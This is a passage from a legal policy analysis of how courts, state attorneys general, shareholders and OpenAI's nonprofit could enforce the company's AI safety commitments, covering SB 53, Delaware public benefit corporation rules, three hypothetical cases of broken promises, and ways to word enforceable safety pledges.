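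California's pending lawsuit may show how far a court will go to enforce safety. The state's Attorney General wants penalties, an injunction and "abatement", an order to remove a hazard to the public. A judge who finds that careless testing is a public nuisance could order OpenAI to fix its test environments. That safety order would rest on harm that had already happened and on what Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) calls "deceptive safety claims", not on OpenAI's founding mission.

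### Shareholder suits against OpenAI Group PBC

Since October 2025, shareholders of OpenAI Group PBC have had another possible way to enforce a safety promise in court. Section 365 requires the company's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation, which for OpenAI is the charitable mission. The statute lets only shareholders who own enough shares sue to enforce this balance, not the other people the company affects.

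Under section 367, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the company when they sue. At the $852 billion valuation that OPB reported in May 2026, that is about $17 billion of shares. The nonprofit and Microsoft each own far more than that. Employees or smaller investors could pool their shares, but a great many of them would have to agree to sue a company that has made them rich.

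A stock market listing would greatly lower this threshold. For a listed company, it is 2 per cent or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. At the same valuation, the amount needed would fall by a factor of about 8,500 to $2 million, which a safety charity or one wealthy donor could afford. But a shareholder who sues on a Delaware company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the disputed decision was made, so buying them after reading about a skipped test would be too late.

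The lower threshold would help other investors too. A fund that lost money when OpenAI delayed a model could sue, claiming that the directors gave shareholders' interests too little weight. The directors would answer that the certificate forbids them to consider those interests on safety issues. The fund might reply that a certificate can't remove a balancing duty imposed by statute. The California Attorney General's memorandum ties the mission-only rule to section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate law, which lets a certificate change how a board runs a company. This probably gives OpenAI the better argument, but combining a mission-only rule with a statutory balancing duty is unusual enough that nobody can be sure.

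It is also unclear whether the 2 per cent threshold applies to a suit over the mission-only rule. Section 367 covers suits to enforce "the balancing requirement", and a rule that forbids balancing seems to be a different requirement. If so, someone with a single share might be able to sue over the rule today. OpenAI would argue that any complaint about how directors weighed the mission is still a balancing claim.

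Even a shareholder who wins might not get much. If the directors have no conflict of interest, their failure to balance properly does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the certificate says it does, so they would probably not have to pay damages themselves. The court would probably order them to make the decision again, and they could prepare better and still reach the same one.

The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, including the standards the board uses to measure progress. California's memorandum requires a public report every year. If the company reported completing tests it had skipped, the report would be good evidence in a lawsuit.

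### The nonprofit's power to act without a court

The nonprofit can remove OpenAI Group PBC's directors without suing, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Neither step requires proving a breach, waiting for harm or persuading a judge, so the nonprofit can avoid all four obstacles to a court order. If it did want to sue as a shareholder, it would need to own 2 per cent of the company, and it owns 26 per cent.

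But the nonprofit must choose to use this power, and most of its directors also run the company they would be disciplining. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at Musk's trial that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He had been asked about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe all of the nonprofit's duties. Still, his answer is worrying because he chairs the body that is supposed to supervise the company's safety decisions.

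### Three broken promises

How much these obstacles matter depends on the case. The table shows which plaintiff would have the best chance in each of three hypothetical cases. The remedies are predictions, because no court has decided a case like these.

| What OpenAI does | Best plaintiff | Claim | Main obstacle | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts pre-release testing short | California's attorney general | Breach of the state's AI safety law, or misleading the public about testing | The published promise may allow shorter tests | A penalty, and perhaps an order to finish the tests |
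| Declines to stop and assist a rival close to AGI | Delaware's attorney general | OpenAI ignored the Charter's principles, or directors considered profit on a safety issue | OpenAI judges whether the conditions apply | An order to reconsider without regard to profit |
| Deletes a safety promise from the Charter | California's attorney general | Breach of the October 2025 memorandum | The memorandum may not fix the Charter's wording | An order to restore the text |

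If OpenAI published a promise to let outside experts test each major model, then released one before they had finished, California could use SB 53 against it. This state law, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state would not need to show that OpenAI had violated its charitable mission or that the model had hurt anyone.

Enforcement would depend largely on which document contained the promise. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain describes it as a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. Under the older document, OpenAI works with outside evaluators, but under the newer one it "may solicit and obtain input", so it could choose not to without breaking the law. California would then have to argue that OpenAI had misled the public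 by advertising the older policy while ignoring it, as the state argues about other safety statements in its current lawsuit.

It is easier to prove that a company failed to publish a report than that it cut a test short, because anyone can check whether a report exists. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. But the penalty under SB 53 is at most $1 million for each violation, which is too small to matter much to a company worth $852 billion. An order to finish the tests would be more useful, but it would come after the release unless the state had heard about the plan in advance. The Safety and Security Committee could act sooner.

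**Refusing to stop and assist** is the hardest of the three cases. If a careful rival seemed likely to reach AGI within two years and OpenAI kept competing, Delaware could point out that it accepted the recapitalisation on condition that OpenAI Group PBC use the Charter's principles, as the Delaware Department of Justice announced. OpenAI would answer that the rival isn't careful enough, or isn't ahead. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. As long as the company believes something like that, it can say that no rival will get there first.

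A judge would be very reluctant to decide which laboratory was winning, and could not force the rival to accept help. An agreement between two leading competitors might raise antitrust questions. A lawsuit as long as Musk's federal case, which took 21 months to reach a verdict, would also use up most of the two years in the Charter's example.

Delaware would do better to argue that the directors considered investors' financial interests when they decided to keep racing. It would have to show that whether to stop is a safety issue. The Safety and Security Committee could help by formally taking up the question, since its decisions fall under the mission-only rule. If Delaware won, the court would probably only send the decision back to the directors, but they would have to explain themselves under oath.

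If OpenAI removed the stop-and-assist clause from the Charter on its website, the deletion would be easy to prove, because a judge could compare the two versions. OpenAI has already published newer principles without the clause and dropped the word "safely" from the mission summary in its tax filings.

In the memorandum with California, OpenAI agreed that the company would publish the Charter "as published at" a particular web address. As with Delaware's condition, the state would insist that this means the text as it stood in October 2025. That reading seems right, because otherwise OpenAI could keep its promise by publishing whatever it liked. The San Francisco court that hears disputes under the memorandum could order OpenAI to put the clause back.

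Winning would achieve little, since OpenAI could restore the Charter's wording and still refuse to stand down for any other developer. Getting early warning of changes to the Charter would also be difficult, because neither the 21-day notice rule nor the nonprofit's approval rights cover them.

### What legal scholars expect

Law scholars Ian Murray and Alexandra Andhov argue in The Conversation that the verdict on Musk's claims shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules for nonprofits. They also doubt OpenAI's internal controls. The nonprofit controls the company "in form", they write, but when its board dismissed Altman in 2023, "commercial interests prevailed".

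*Developments in the Law*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, similarly concludes that the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic "may not be well equipped" to ensure safety. It attributes part of the problem to "superstakeholders", meaning the scarce employees and large technology companies that an AI startup can't do without. Directors' legal duties don't bind these employees and companies, who can threaten to leave or to withhold computing power, which is roughly how Altman got his job back.

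Other scholars have more faith in the courts. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, took the March 2025 injunction ruling to mean that there "might well be" a charitable trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). He thought the judge wanted more evidence before using the "extreme remedy" of a preliminary injunction. Michael Dorff had also seen the ruling as a win for Musk.

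These views conflict less than they seem to. Grundfest and Dorff were discussing whether a court might stop a single transaction, which judges do regularly. The sceptics are concerned with a company's behaviour year after year, when nobody is asking a court to approve anything. A safety promise mostly governs that continuing behaviour, so the sceptics' argument is probably stronger on safety, even if Musk had a reasonable chance of blocking the restructuring.

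### Wording a court could enforce

These obstacles suggest how to write a more enforceable promise. Instead of committing to "adequate" outside testing, a company might say: "The company will not release a new model until an outside tester approved by the Safety and Security Committee has had the final version for 30 days and delivered a written report."

A judge could tell whether the company had kept this promise by checking two dates and a document. Releasing the model too early would itself be the breach, so the court would not have to predict a disaster. Directors could not defend a shorter test as a business judgement, because the promise would leave them no discretion over its length. An order barring release until the report arrives would also be easy to supervise. The promise would still need to define "new model", or the company could avoid it by calling its next model an update.

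The stop-and-assist clause needs more work. OpenAI could let a panel of outside experts decide each year whether a careful rival was close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI. It could also replace the promise of assistance with a simpler one, such as a 90-day pause in training larger models while the two companies negotiate, because a court can order a pause but can't make two competitors work well together.

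Whether a court can enforce a safety promise depends as much on where the promise appears as on its wording. As Not For Private Gain argued before the restructuring, a public benefit corporation's directors have to put its mission first only if its certificate of incorporation says so. A promise on a web page is also much easier to change than one in the certificate. The certificate could also set the consequence of a breach, and a contract could give an independent charity the right to sue, so that enforcement would not depend on who was attorney general.

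Precise promises can become outdated because testing methods change quickly. A rule that made sense in 2027 might be useless by 2029. By September 2026, the Preparedness Framework had gone 17 months without an update and still described OpenAI's old corporate structure. A company could deal with this by allowing changes that the nonprofit approves in writing after notifying the states. A company that doesn't want to be bound is a harder problem. SB 53 made OpenAI's published framework enforceable, and OpenAI responded with a second, narrower framework for the law to cover.
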